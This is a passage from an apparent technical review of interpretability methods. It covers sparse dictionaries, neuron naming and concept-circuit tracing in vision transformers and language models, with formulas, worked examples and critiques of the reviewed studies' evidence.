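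The backbone accounted for more than 90% of the variation on three measures and more than 60% on five. The autoencoder's settings mattered more than the backbone only for reconstruction error. Autoencoders trained on MAE, the network that learns to fill in hidden patches, produced features with no more spatial structure than chance, whatever the settings. Features from the other four backbones had strong spatial structure, so their activations formed coherent regions in the image.

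These percentages depend on the range of settings that Gohil and colleagues tried, since a wider range would give the settings more influence. But the result for MAE held for every setting they tested. It suggests that maps of where a feature is active, like those Chen and colleagues use to interpret features, may be of little use for some networks. Success at reading concepts in CLIP is therefore weak evidence that the same procedure will work on MAE.

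Two common ways of choosing a dictionary also proved unreliable. Reconstruction error and preserved performance on later tasks gave substantially different results across backbones. Monosemanticity, which measures how consistently a feature responds to one kind of image, did not predict how well the features separated similar classes. For example, a feature that responds only to birds is consistent but cannot help distinguish a sparrow from a finch.

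The benchmarks can be noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the standard test suite for language-model autoencoders, partly by repeating the measurements on a fixed autoencoder with different random seeds. He advises against using two of the suite's measures because they performed so badly. One concerns the removal of spurious correlations, which is also a main application of concept circuits.

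### Naming neurons instead of dictionary features

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own neurons are often good enough units for a circuit. If so, researchers could name those neurons and do without a dictionary.

Earlier comparisons favoured dictionary features partly because they used the wrong MLP units, taking the MLP's outputs instead of its neuron activations. An MLP computes a list of neuron activations, applying a nonlinear function to each, and then multiplies the list by a matrix, so each number in the output is a weighted sum of all the activations. If one neuron responds to plural nouns, its activation is a single number, but it contributes to thousands of numbers in the output. A circuit built from outputs would have to include many of them to capture that one neuron.

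Arora and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. They ranked candidates by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others. Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of dictionary features.

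A better attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. Integrated gradients needed ten backward passes per example in Arora and colleagues' setup. RelP needs only one because it holds factors in the network's nonlinear steps fixed, much as circuit-tracer does. About 200 neurons chosen with RelP were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, and ablating them removed almost all of it. The researchers ran these tests on the original model, so RelP's approximation affected only the choice of neurons.

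This casts some doubt on the choice of units in the localizer experiments, which mostly selected coordinates of the residual stream. Those coordinates mix the contributions of many neurons, and Arora and colleagues needed far more of them than neurons for a faithful circuit. Running the same localizers on neuron activations might give clearer results.

To name the neurons in a circuit, Arora and colleagues used existing descriptions that a language model had written for every neuron in the version of Llama tuned for conversation. The model wrote 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and a second model predicted the neuron's activations from each one. The description that gave the best predictions became the neuron's name. Semantic label quality is based on much the same principle.

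Arora and colleagues used these descriptions to study how the model answers the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They selected 257 neurons by attribution, picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state.

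One neuron, described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", had an especially clear effect. Across 50 questions about state capitals, altering its activation alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The evidence for the other names is weaker, since 234 of the 257 neurons were not chosen for their descriptions. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

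Using neurons would avoid both training a dictionary for every layer of every new network and the error nodes that dictionaries require. There can also be fewer candidates. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 MLP neurons, while a standard set of dictionaries for it has 425,984 features. However, most features are off on any given input, so only about 10,700 to 31,100 can receive a nonzero attribution score for one example. A dictionary may therefore leave fewer candidates to consider at a time than neurons would.

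It is uncertain whether neurons would work as well for images. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs, in which one set of values controls how much of another passes through, may make language models' neurons sparser, but ViT-B/16's MLPs have no gates. A test on vision transformers would need to compare the two kinds of unit at equal faithfulness and then score their names.

### Taking names from brain scans

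*SAEs-BrainMap* (Mao, 2026) names features using regions of the human brain instead of a vocabulary. Neuroscientists already know what these regions respond to most. For example, the fusiform face area responds more to faces than to other objects, so a feature that is active on the same photographs as this region may also respond to faces.

The 2025 version of the work by Mao and colleagues describes the comparison, which uses brain scans of eight people who each viewed up to 10,000 photographs, up to three times per photograph. A scan divides the brain into small volumes called voxels. For each voxel, Mao and colleagues list its responses to all the photographs, make a matching list of a feature's activations, and rescale both lists to have a mean of zero and the same spread. The cosine similarity of the two lists is then their correlation.

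For each brain region, Mao selects the 100 features that correlate with it most. CLIP then compares the images that activate those features most strongly with text prompts, to check that the images show what the region is known to prefer. The method identifies features for faces, bodies, places, words and food.

In the 2025 version, the correlation between a voxel and its best-matching feature averaged only 0.24 across all voxels, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in a voxel's responses. Scans are noisy, so even an ideal feature would have a correlation well below 1. Faces and bodies also tend to appear in the same photographs, so it is hard to tell from the correlation which one a feature represents. The CLIP check helps with this, but it reintroduces CLIP's biases.

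Brain data provide evidence that doesn't depend on a network's training, which is useful for the few broad concepts with well-studied brain regions. They cannot supply names as specific as "dotted fur" or "stop sign", so they could be used to check only a small part of a vocabulary like ViSAE's.

### Choosing the concepts before training

All of these methods name features after they exist. *Concept-SAE* (2025) criticises this order because it limits researchers to checking whether a network has features for the concepts they care about. A researcher who needs a "water" feature to test a bird classifier may find that the dictionary doesn't have one or has merged water with "boat".

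Concept-SAE instead assigns some dictionary entries to chosen concepts and supervises them during training. Each training image is labeled with which of these concepts are present and where. An entry for "water" should therefore be active on the patches that show water. The location labels help separate concepts that often occur together, such as a boat and the water around it, because they occupy different patches.

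This requires annotated images for every concept, which is realistic for a few dozen concepts but would be very laborious for the 16,000 in ViSAE's vocabulary. It also makes unexpected shortcuts harder to find, because researchers can only annotate concepts they have thought of. An entry trained to detect water has the same limitation as a trained probe, so researchers still have to change its activation and measure the effect on the label.

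## Linking concepts across layers into a circuit

Lists of named features show which concepts are present in each layer of a network. To turn these lists into a circuit, researchers must also work out how much each concept contributes to concepts in later layers. Tracing the first visual circuits, in the image classifier InceptionV1, took a lot of manual work. Newer methods find the links automatically by intervening on the network, estimating effects from a gradient, or calculating them from a dictionary's weights.

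### Removing one concept at a time

Li and colleagues use intervention in ViSAE. As in the earlier example of "lights" and "bus", they set one active concept to zero, rebuild the layer, run the next block and record how far each later concept falls. They then restore the concept and do the same for the next one. A formula for the edge from concept $i$ in layer $L$ to concept $j$ in layer $L+1$ is

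$$e_{i \to j} = z_j^{L+1}\big(\hat{x}^{L}\big) - z_j^{L+1}\big(\hat{x}^{L}_{-i}\big)$$

Here $\hat{x}^{L}$ is the layer rebuilt from all its concepts, $\hat{x}^{L}_{-i}$ is the layer rebuilt without concept $i$, and $z_j^{L+1}$ is the activation of concept $j$ after the next block. Both terms use a rebuilt layer because a dictionary is imperfect, so decoding changes the layer slightly even if every concept is still there. These invented numbers show the difference:

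| Concept in the next layer | Original layer | Rebuilt with all concepts | Rebuilt without "lights" | Edge from "lights" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bus" | 5.4 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| "stop sign" | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| "school" | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 |

Comparing the last activation of "bus" with the original 5.4 would give a difference of 1.9 instead of 1.5. The extra 0.4 is reconstruction error, which would appear in every edge leading to "bus", whichever concept was missing. The negative edge means "lights" was suppressing "school". A circuit that shows only decreases in activation leaves out such inhibitory links.

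Tracing needs fewer ablations than an exhaustive search because only a few concepts are active in each layer. Suppose the dictionary has 6,144 features per layer, the size Chen and colleagues chose, and the photograph activates 20 of them in each layer. In a twelve-layer network, every layer except the last can influence a next layer, so tracing takes 11 × 20 = 220 ablations. Ablating every feature would take 11 × 6,144 = 67,584, about 300 times as many.

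Skipping inactive features loses no edges, because setting a feature to zero has no effect if it is already zero. Each ablation runs only one block and measures the links to every concept in the next layer. The 220 ablations therefore take about as much computation as 18 complete forward passes, plus the encoding and decoding. This estimate excludes training a dictionary for each layer on the probing suite, which researchers have to do only once per network.

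Twenty active concepts may be too low an estimate for a whole photograph. In Chen and colleagues' dictionary, about 35 features are active on each patch, and different patches show different things, so one photograph could activate several hundred features in a layer. If 500 were active per layer and each was ablated on all patches at once, the tracing would take 5,500 ablations, which is still only a twelfth of the number needed for an exhaustive search.

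The circuit describes only the concepts in this photograph. An inactive concept has no edges, so the circuit doesn't show that the absence of "rails" matters to the decision, even if "rails" would have changed the label from "school bus" to "tram".

### Growing circuits from single neurons

Researchers can also link a network's own neurons, which avoids training a dictionary. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) describe a method that finds several small circuits for one photograph, each meant to represent a single concept. They applied it to the MLP neurons of vision transformers and to convolutional networks, an older design that slides small pattern detectors across the image. Each of these detectors counts as one neuron.

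A circuit starts from a root neuron, which is one whose activation on the photograph ranks in the top 1% across a whole image collection. Kwon and colleagues then set this neuron to zero and measure the effect on every neuron $i$ in the next layer. The result is the Neuron Sensitivity Score:

$$S_{\text{NS},i} = \frac{\max(0,\; a_i - \hat{a}_i)}{\sum_k \max(0,\; a_k - \hat{a}_k)}$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's normal activation and $\hat{a}_i$ is its activation without the source neuron. If the activations of four neurons fall by 0.8, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.1, the scores are 0.8, 0.1, 0 and 0.1. The division removes any information about the size of the effect. A source that caused falls a thousand times smaller would give its targets the same four scores, so the scores can rank the targets of one neuron but can't show that the neuron has little influence.

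The Semantic Flow Score tests whether the two neurons respond to similar things. It compares the sets of images that activate the source and the target most strongly, $\mathcal{S}_{\text{src}}$ and $\mathcal{S}_{\text{tgt}}$:

$$S_{\text{SF}} = \frac{|\mathcal{S}_{\text{src}} \cap \mathcal{S}_{\text{tgt}}|}{|\mathcal{S}_{\text{src}}|}$$

If 6 of the source's 20 top images are also among the target's, the score is 0.3. Kwon and colleagues added this test because one neuron can strongly affect another even when the two share no visible theme.

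A target neuron joins the circuit if it passes both a sensitivity threshold and a semantic threshold. The sensitivity threshold comes from a statistical method for rare events, which fits a curve to the highest scores (the top 5% or 10%) to decide which are exceptional. The semantic threshold is the average score in the target's layer. Each new member becomes a source, and the search continues layer by layer until no more neurons qualify. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in the convolutional network ResNet50, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

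The semantic test probably favours links in which the concept changes little. In one of Kwon and colleagues' examples, a circuit for a peacock runs from blue tones to blue scales and blue patterns on decorative objects. A link from "wheel" to "bus" would be harder to find, because the images that activate a wheel neuron most strongly might show bicycles and tractors, which would not be among the top images for a bus neuron. The average overlap between neurons may be low enough for some links of this kind to pass, but the method seems better suited to following one concept as it becomes more specific than to showing how parts combine into an object.

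To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues ablated all the neurons in them for 100 photographs. In four convolutional networks, the average logit fell from 18.2 to 9.6. It fell to 15.9 when they ablated the same number of random neurons, and to 16.6 when they ablated neurons outside the circuits. In three vision transformers, ablating the circuits reduced average accuracy from 74% to 40%, while random ablation left it at 73%.

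These results show that the circuits contain important neurons, but the controls are weak. The search starts from neurons that respond unusually strongly to the photograph, while a random neuron may hardly respond to it. Comparing the circuits with equally active neurons that failed the two tests would show whether the tests add anything beyond selecting for strong responses.

Kwon and colleagues tested the edges more directly by removing them from the last block of ResNet50, starting with those that had the highest sensitivity scores. Performance fell as they removed these edges, although an earlier gradient-based method ranked the edges slightly better. The circuits also helped explain why ResNet50 had labelled a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Silencing a circuit associated with soccer balls raised the score for the correct label.

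### Linking clusters of image regions and groups of neurons

An earlier method, *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024), is named after the connectome, a full description of a brain's elements and connections. The aim was to make a comparable map of a network's concepts without choosing the concepts in advance.

The method starts with 50 photographs of each class of object. It uses the network's activations to divide each photograph into regions, starting at the deepest layer and splitting the regions further in earlier layers. It then cuts out the regions, runs each through the network on its own, and groups those with similar activations. Each group is a concept, such as "wheel" or "asphalt", but a person has to interpret the pictures to name it.

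To link an earlier concept to a later one, Kowal and colleagues train a classifier to separate the earlier concept's regions from random images. The classifier's weights give a direction in the earlier layer. For every region that belongs to the later concept, they use a gradient to calculate whether a small step in that direction brings the later layer's activation closer to the centre of the later concept's group. The edge weight is

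$$e = \frac{\text{number of regions for which the step brings it closer}}{\text{number of regions in the later concept}}$$

An irrelevant direction would score around 0.5, so they discard edges that don't differ significantly from this value. The weight measures how consistently one concept supports another, regardless of the strength of the effect. A direction that brings every region slightly closer scores 1, while one that has a large effect on 70% of regions and none on the others scores 0.7.

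In a circuit for "tow truck", the concepts "wheel" and "asphalt" lead to "wheel on the road". Across several networks, the number of concepts per class peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through the layers and fell to around two near the end, usually one for the object and one for its background. This suggests background shortcuts may often be visible in the last layers, where there are few concepts to inspect.

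Mapping four layers took an average of 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while mapping every layer took 36 hours. The number of possible concept pairs grows quickly as more layers are linked, and the procedure repeats its classifiers with 20 different sets of random images.

The nodes in this map are directions in a layer, which don't identify particular neurons. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) links groups of neurons instead, starting from a class's output and working backwards. For each target neuron, it finds the 50 image patches that activate the neuron most strongly, from about 2,500 patches cropped at three sizes. It then looks for up to 16 neurons in the previous layer whose removal would push as many of those patches as possible out of the top 50. If only 10 of the original patches remain in the top 50 after the removal, those neurons were evidently important to what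 the target responds to.

A layer of 512 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible sets of 16, too many to test, so Cao and colleagues score each neuron separately with integrated gradients and select the 16 with the highest scores. In 15,000 comparisons per layer, random sets of neurons rarely had more effect than the selected ones. For single neurons, the correlation between the score and the effect of removing the neuron was above 0.6 in every layer.

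The method uses groups to deal with polysemantic neurons. If a neuron's top patches include both petals and fur, the method puts them into separate clusters and calculates a link for each cluster. Neurons with similar clusters go into the same group, and the edge between two groups is the sum of the links between their members. GPT-4o names the groups based on the patches.

Cao and colleagues applied the method to photographs that ResNet50 had wrongly labelled "bee". The circuit contained groups for bees, pink petals and green backgrounds, and most of the mislabelled pictures strongly activated the petal and background groups. Ablating either of those two groups changed the label, while ablating random neurons had a negligible effect. This is good evidence that the groups contributed to the errors, but it doesn't isolate the concepts, because ablation removes each neuron entirely. A neuron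 in the petal group that also responds to fur would lose both functions.

Both methods define concepts by example images, and people can disagree about what those images have in common. Kwon and colleagues surveyed 33 people, and 70% thought the Granular Concept Circuits method captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than the Visual Concept Connectome. The survey measured how clear the circuits looked to people, but a circuit can look clear without describing what the network does.

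### Reading links from a dictionary's weights

All these methods need images to measure a link. Chen and colleagues instead calculate links from the weights of a cross-layer transcoder, which could describe the network in general rather than a circuit for one photograph or class. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced cross-layer transcoders for language models in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), where they used one to replace the MLPs of an 18-layer model.

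Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the predicted output of the MLP in its own layer and in every later layer:

$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, z^{l'}$$

Here $z^{l'}$ is the list of features in layer $l'$, and $\hat{y}^{\,l}$ is the predicted MLP output in layer $l$. These outputs accumulate in the residual stream, which later features read. The weight of the link from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ is therefore the dot product of everything $s$ writes before $t$ reads the stream and the pattern that $t$ looks for:

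$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l \in L_{st}} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

where $L_{st}$ is the set of layers between the two features. Suppose a stream has only two coordinates and "fur" writes (1, 0) in one layer and (0.5, 0.5) in the next, for a total of (1.5, 0.5). If "dog" looks for the pattern (0.6, 0.8), the weight is 1.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.3.

Twelve layers with 6,144 features each contain about 2.5 billion cross-layer feature pairs. Once the transcoder exists, matrix multiplication gives the weight of every pair without running any images through the network.

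Many of these weights are misleading. The stream has only 768 coordinates, so the directions of unrelated features overlap, as the arrows for "yellow", "wheel" and "whiskers" did in the earlier example. Two features can therefore have a large weight between them even if they are almost never active together. Chen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each weight by the probability that both features are active:

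$$\hat{w}_{s \to t} = P(a_s > 0 \text{ and } a_t > 0)\; w_{s \to t}$$

For example, a weight of 2 between features that are active together in 0.1% of cases becomes 0.002, while a weight of 0.5 between features active together in 10% of cases becomes 0.05, so the second link now ranks higher.

The original weights are independent of the input, but the reweighted ones depend on the image collection because the probability does. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as independent of the input. The link between huskies and snow, for example, will be stronger in a collection where huskies appear on snow more often. The correction also weakens real links between rare concepts, including any shortcut that the network uses only occasionally.

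The complete graph is too large to read, so they extract a smaller circuit for each class. They start with the last-layer features that are most active on pictures of the class, add the few features from earlier layers with the strongest links to them, and repeat until there is nothing more to add.

Chen and colleagues tested these circuits on 50 random ImageNet classes in three networks. These were CLIP, DINO (which learns from images without labels) and a vision transformer trained on labelled images. For each class, they set the ten most important earlier concepts to their average activations and measured the accuracy:

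| Concepts ablated | CLIP | DINO | Labelled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Ten at random | 66% | 73% | 66% |
| Top ten by weight alone | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| Top ten by co-activation alone | 50% | 72% | 62% |
| Top ten by reweighted score | 22% | 62% | 44% |

The combined score found more important concepts than either part alone in all three networks. The co-activation row is a stricter control than the random one, since most random features would be inactive on a given picture. For CLIP, the combined score and this control differ by 28 points, which is convincing even though random ablation moved accuracy six points in the wrong direction.

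The evidence for DINO is much weaker. Ablating its top ten concepts lowered accuracy by only 14 points, 10 more than the co-activation control did. DINO may spread information about a class over more concepts, so removing ten does less damage. Or the dictionary may suit DINO less well, because Chen and colleagues chose its size and sparsity in tests on CLIP.

This experiment supports the choice of concepts more than the links between them. A concept can be important for recognising a dog without acting through the features the circuit connects it to. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their general graphs do not fully capture causal relations. One could check a link by setting the source to zero and seeing whether the target falls, as in ViSAE. The weights would then be used to choose which links to test.

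Cao and colleagues' results support this caution. Neurons they selected by integrated gradients influenced a target more than those with the largest connecting weights, although these weights were the network's own and not a transcoder's. Measured by the share of top patches replaced, the gap was about 8 percentage points for ResNet50 but only about 1 point for the convolutional network GoogLeNet.

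### Combining the patches of an image

A circuit for one photograph covers 197 positions, one for each patch plus the CLS token. With 35 active features at each position, a layer has up to 6,895 active entries, and there are up to 48 million possible links between two layers. Nobody could read such a graph, even after removing most of the weaker links.

Chen and colleagues treat a feature as one node wherever it appears in the image. In the school-bus circuit, for example, "wheels" is one node however many patches show a wheel. For each pair of features, they estimate the link at every position with attribution patching, multiplying the source's activation by the gradient of the target's activation. They sum the estimates over all positions, drop nodes that contribute little to the label, and then drop weak edges between the remaining nodes.

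Adding up effects across positions can hide links that work in opposite directions. If "green" raises "bus" by 2 through one patch and lowers it by 2 through another, the combined edge is zero. The circuit also leaves out where the concepts are, so it can link "wheels" and "windows" to "bus" but can't show whether the wheels have to be below the windows.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) simplifies the computation differently. It adapts the replacement model of *Circuit Tracing* to vision transformers, using features in the residual stream in place of the network's computations. Each block adds its output to this stream, so an edge between features in two successive layers can represent the combined effect of a whole block. The graph then needs no separate nodes for the attention heads and neurons that process each of the 197 positions.

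Kim and colleagues report that the resulting circuits are small enough for a person to interpret and still faithful to the network. They also analysed 6,600 features across all layers and found the usual progression from simple patterns to meaningful objects. Some specialised features represent curves and others positions in the image. Position features could help with the wheels-and-windows problem, because a concept such as "lower half" could appear in the circuit as its own node. However, combining a block's operations means that an edge no longer shows whether one concept influenced another through attention or the MLP.

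### Links that the circuits leave out

The methods differ in which connections they can detect:

| Method | Nodes | Influence through attention | Links that skip layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSAE | Named dictionary features | Included, but mixed with the MLP's effect | Only as a chain of neighbouring links |
| Granular Concept Circuits | Single neurons | Included, but mixed with the MLP's effect | No |
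| NeurFlow | Groups of neurons | Not tested, because convolutional networks have no attention | No |
| Visual Concept Connectome | Clusters of image regions | Included in the gradient for transformers | Yes |
| Cross-layer transcoder weights | Dictionary features | Mostly left out | Yes |

The transcoder weights omit attention, which is a serious gap. An MLP processes each position separately, so information about a wheel can reach the CLS token only through attention. The weight formula describes one feature writing to the stream and another reading from it at the same position. It could therefore miss the step that moves information about the wheel from a patch to the position where the network computes the label. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that their transcoders reflect attention only indirectly.

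A possible remedy is to train dictionaries for attention as well. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, an online research post, proposes two dictionaries per layer, one for the attention output and one for the MLP output. Each feature then receives input from only a small set of earlier features, so the sparse links are part of the model and researchers don't have to extract them afterwards. Like attribution graphs, this method would not explain why a head attended to one patch rather than another.

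Links can skip layers because the residual stream carries forward what earlier blocks wrote to it. ViSAE's dictionaries read the stream itself, so "yellow" can appear as a feature in every layer, with an edge from each layer's "yellow" to the next. In the school-bus example, it appears in three of the five layers shown. A thick edge between two "yellow" nodes may therefore mean only that the information passed through the block unchanged.

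The Granular Concept Circuits method has more trouble linking concepts across layers in transformers because its nodes are MLP neurons. A neuron can write "yellow" to the residual stream without affecting any neuron in the next block. The sensitivity threshold would then correctly exclude every target, and the circuit would end there even if a much later block uses the information.

How much these links matter probably depends on the network. Chen and colleagues added up the edge weights by layer and found that the network trained on labels relied mainly on links between neighbouring layers. In CLIP, the links were densest among the deep layers, and in DINO they were strongest among the early and middle layers. If this pattern is typical, tracing only neighbouring layers would miss the least in networks trained on labels. However, the comparison covers only one network of each type, and the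 weights leave out most of the effect of attention.

Measuring each edge in a chain can also give a wrong impression of how the first concept affects the last. Suppose setting "grid" to zero lowers "lights" by 10%, and setting "lights" to zero removes "bus" entirely. Setting "grid" to zero might then lower "bus" by 10%, by much more, or not at all if "lights" has to fall below a threshold before "bus" changes. Researchers can measure this effect directly by setting "grid" to zero and running the rest of the network, which takes only one extra partial pass per concept.

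Every method in the table measures the influence of one source at a time, so all of them have trouble with concepts that interact. If either "wheels" or "windows" is enough to activate "bus", removing just one has no effect, as with the two heads that copy "Mary", so both edges are zero. If "bus" instead needs both concepts and has an activation of 4, removing either one lowers it by 4. The two edges then add up to 8, twice the activation they are supposed to explain.

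Cao and colleagues' measurements suggest that such interactions are common. Their scores correlated most strongly with the effect of removing single neurons, and the correlation declined as they removed larger sets, which would not happen if the effects added up. Kwon and colleagues call their method a first-order approximation, since testing every combination of neurons is infeasible.

Testing pairs is more realistic once recording has produced a shortlist. Twenty active concepts form 190 pairs, so searching eleven layers would take 2,090 ablations, each running a single block. Without the shortlist, 6,144 features per layer would give about 208 million pairs across the eleven layers. Testing pairs would identify the "wheels or windows" case, but not a concept with three interchangeable causes.

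## Tracing backwards from a trained probe

Most of the language-model circuits so far explain an output, such as the logit for "Mary". But a network can represent a concept without expressing it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that processes a toxic quotation in a harassment report and then predicts the word "removed". An attribution graph that starts from the logit for "removed" explains the choice of that word but may leave out how the model recognised the quotation as toxic. The paper calls this the token bottleneck.

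A trained probe provides a different starting point, because researchers can trace its score backwards as they would trace a logit.

### Splitting the score into contributions

A linear probe's score is the dot product of its weights $w$ with the residual stream $x$. (Its constant is the same for every input, so it can be ignored here.) Since the stream is a running sum, the score is also a sum, with one term for everything that earlier layers wrote. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, each active feature $k$ writes its activation $a_k$ times its decoder direction $d_k$, which gives

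$$S = w \cdot x = \sum_k a_k\,(w \cdot d_k) + w \cdot r$$

where $r$ is the rest of the stream: the input embedding, the attention outputs, and whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct. This equation is exact.

Suppose a stream has two coordinates, a toxicity probe has the weights (0.6, 0.8), and three features account for everything in the stream:

| Feature | Activation | Direction | Direction · probe | Contribution |
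|---|---|---|---|---|
| "insult" | 5 | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| "quotation" | 4 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| "polite wording" | 2 | (−1, 0) | −0.6 | −1.2 |

The contributions add up to 3.8. Calculating the score directly from the stream, (6.2, 0.1), gives the same result: 0.6 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 3.8. "Quotation" is strongly active but contributes nothing because its direction is perpendicular to the probe's.

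These are only the direct contributions. "Insult" might also activate a later feature, "hostility", which then raises the score. To measure that link, researchers use a formula from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). They multiply the activation of "insult" by the weight between the two features, which is the same kind of dot product as in Chen and colleagues' graphs. They repeat this step until they reach the input text. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had already traced backwards from a single feature in a small model, which predicted a repeat of the word "board", to an attention head that copied earlier occurrences of the word.

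The indirect links are less exact than the split of the score, because the tracing holds normalisation factors and attention patterns fixed, as circuit-tracer does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends treating large attributions as candidates to check by patching or ablation.

### Building a circuit for a concept

Palit and colleagues call their method Concept-Targeted Attribution. They applied it to toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning, mainly in Gemma-2-2B, and repeated the work in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. For reasoning, they contrasted questions that need several steps with questions about a single fact. The method has four steps:

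1. Fit a probe at every layer. They ran 5,000 texts with the concept and 5,000 without it, saved the residual stream at the last token, and averaged each group. The probe's direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1.
2. Choose a layer. A late layer may only be carrying information that earlier layers wrote, so they looked for the layer where the average score on texts with the concept rises most steeply. In Gemma, this was layer 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for reasoning and 14 for truthfulness.
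3. Attribute the score to features. They replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and used gradients to calculate each feature's influence on the score and on later features.
4. Prune the graph. They kept the features that account for 80% of the effect on the target, then the links that account for 95% of the remaining effect.

The resulting circuit is for one prompt and ends in the probe's score. At the chosen layers in Gemma, the probes' accuracy on new texts ranged from 80% for sentiment to 90% for toxicity.

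### How much the circuits overlap

For 50 prompts per concept, Palit and colleagues also traced an ordinary circuit from the next token's logit. They then ablated the features that appeared only in the probe circuit, only in the token circuit, or in both. The table gives the average probe score in Gemma, followed by the share of prompts whose most likely next token changed.

| Features ablated | Toxicity | Sentiment | Reasoning | Truthfulness |
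|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 28.3 | −21.4 | 41.9 |
| Only in the probe circuit | 41.3 (0%) | −12.1 (0%) | −16.4 (0%) | 29.8 (25%) |
| Only in the token circuit | 101.8 (100%) | 28.7 (100%) | −20.9 (92%) | 41.8 (100%) |
| In both circuits | 36.5 (38%) | 0.6 (30%) | −11.2 (17%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Palit and colleagues interpret their results as a double dissociation and conclude that knowing and saying depend on separate circuits. The toxicity results come closest to a double dissociation. Ablating about 190 probe-only features cut the probe's score by 60% without changing the next token for any prompt, while ablating about 347 token-only features did the reverse.

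But the complete circuits overlap, with between 46% and 60% of the features in each probe circuit also appearing in the token circuit. For toxicity, ablating the roughly 166 shared features lowered the score slightly more than ablating the 190 probe-only features did. For truthfulness, ablating the shared features removed 93% of the score. The experiment therefore shows only that some features serve mainly one purpose.

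The token measure is also less sensitive than the probe score because it registers only a new top choice, while the probe score registers any change. An ablation that lowered the probability of "removed" from 0.9 to 0.6 would count as having no effect on the token measure. Any features in the token-only set that come from layers after the probe cannot affect the probe's score. The token-only sets were also about two to four times as large as the probe-only sets. Ablating the same number of random active features would show how often the next token changes simply because that many features are missing.

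The reasoning result is harder to interpret because the probe gave a negative score on every test prompt, so the circuit explains why the probe did not detect reasoning. In Llama, the toxicity result held up, but the truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate, and ablating its roughly 11 exclusive features had almost no effect. Ablating the sentiment features moved the sentiment probe's score from −0.47 to 2.40, which looks more like a push towards the opposite sentiment than the removal of a concept.

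### What the circuits reveal about the probes

The circuits can show what a probe has learned to detect. Palit and colleagues trained the toxicity probe on pairs of toxic sentences and cleaned-up versions with the same meaning, intending to isolate harmful intent by keeping the topic constant. But two features in the first layer explain much of the probe's score. One responds to slurs about mental capacity, and the other to expletives and other slurs. Cleaning up a sentence removes these words, so the probe could do well by detecting vocabulary.

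The other probes have similar problems. The most informative sentiment feature appeared for 87 of 100 prompts but was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews. One of the main truthfulness features responds to place names, probably because many of the false statements put a city in the wrong country. A reasoning feature responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", which are common in one of the two question collections. A probe could have these problems and still be highly accurate on held-out texts from the same collections.

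Palit and colleagues also used 35 statistics of the graphs, such as how much of the influence is concentrated in a few features, to predict the probe's accuracy at each layer. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.91 in Gemma. In Llama, removing the differences between concepts reduced the correlation to 0.34, with a confidence interval that included zero. They suggest that the graph's shape could indicate how well a layer encodes a concept without the need for a probe. However, these graphs start from a probe, whose accuracy can be measured directly with labelled texts.

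### Learning a mask over frozen weights

*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) presents an earlier method that needs no sparse dictionary. The researchers start with a guess about something the network calculates on the way to its answer, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They then search one attention step or MLP at a time for neurons that calculate it. They call this circuit probing, although they train a mask that keeps some neurons and removes the others, while the network's weights stay frozen.

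Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{neighbours}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(\beta s_i)$$

The first term is low when inputs with the same label, such as "plural", produce similar outputs and inputs with different labels produce different ones. The second term penalises keeping many neurons. Computing gradients requires a mask that can change gradually, so the function $\sigma$ turns each trainable number $s_i$ into a value between 0 and 1. Raising $\beta$ during training pushes these values towards 0 or 1. For $s_i = 0.05$, the mask value is 0.51 when $\beta$ is 1 and almost exactly 1 when $\beta$ is 200.

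Lepori and colleagues test the result in two ways. They save the masked part's output for one example of each label and check whether its output for each new example is closest to the saved output with the same label. Then they invert the mask, which deletes the circuit and keeps everything else, and measure how the network's answers change.

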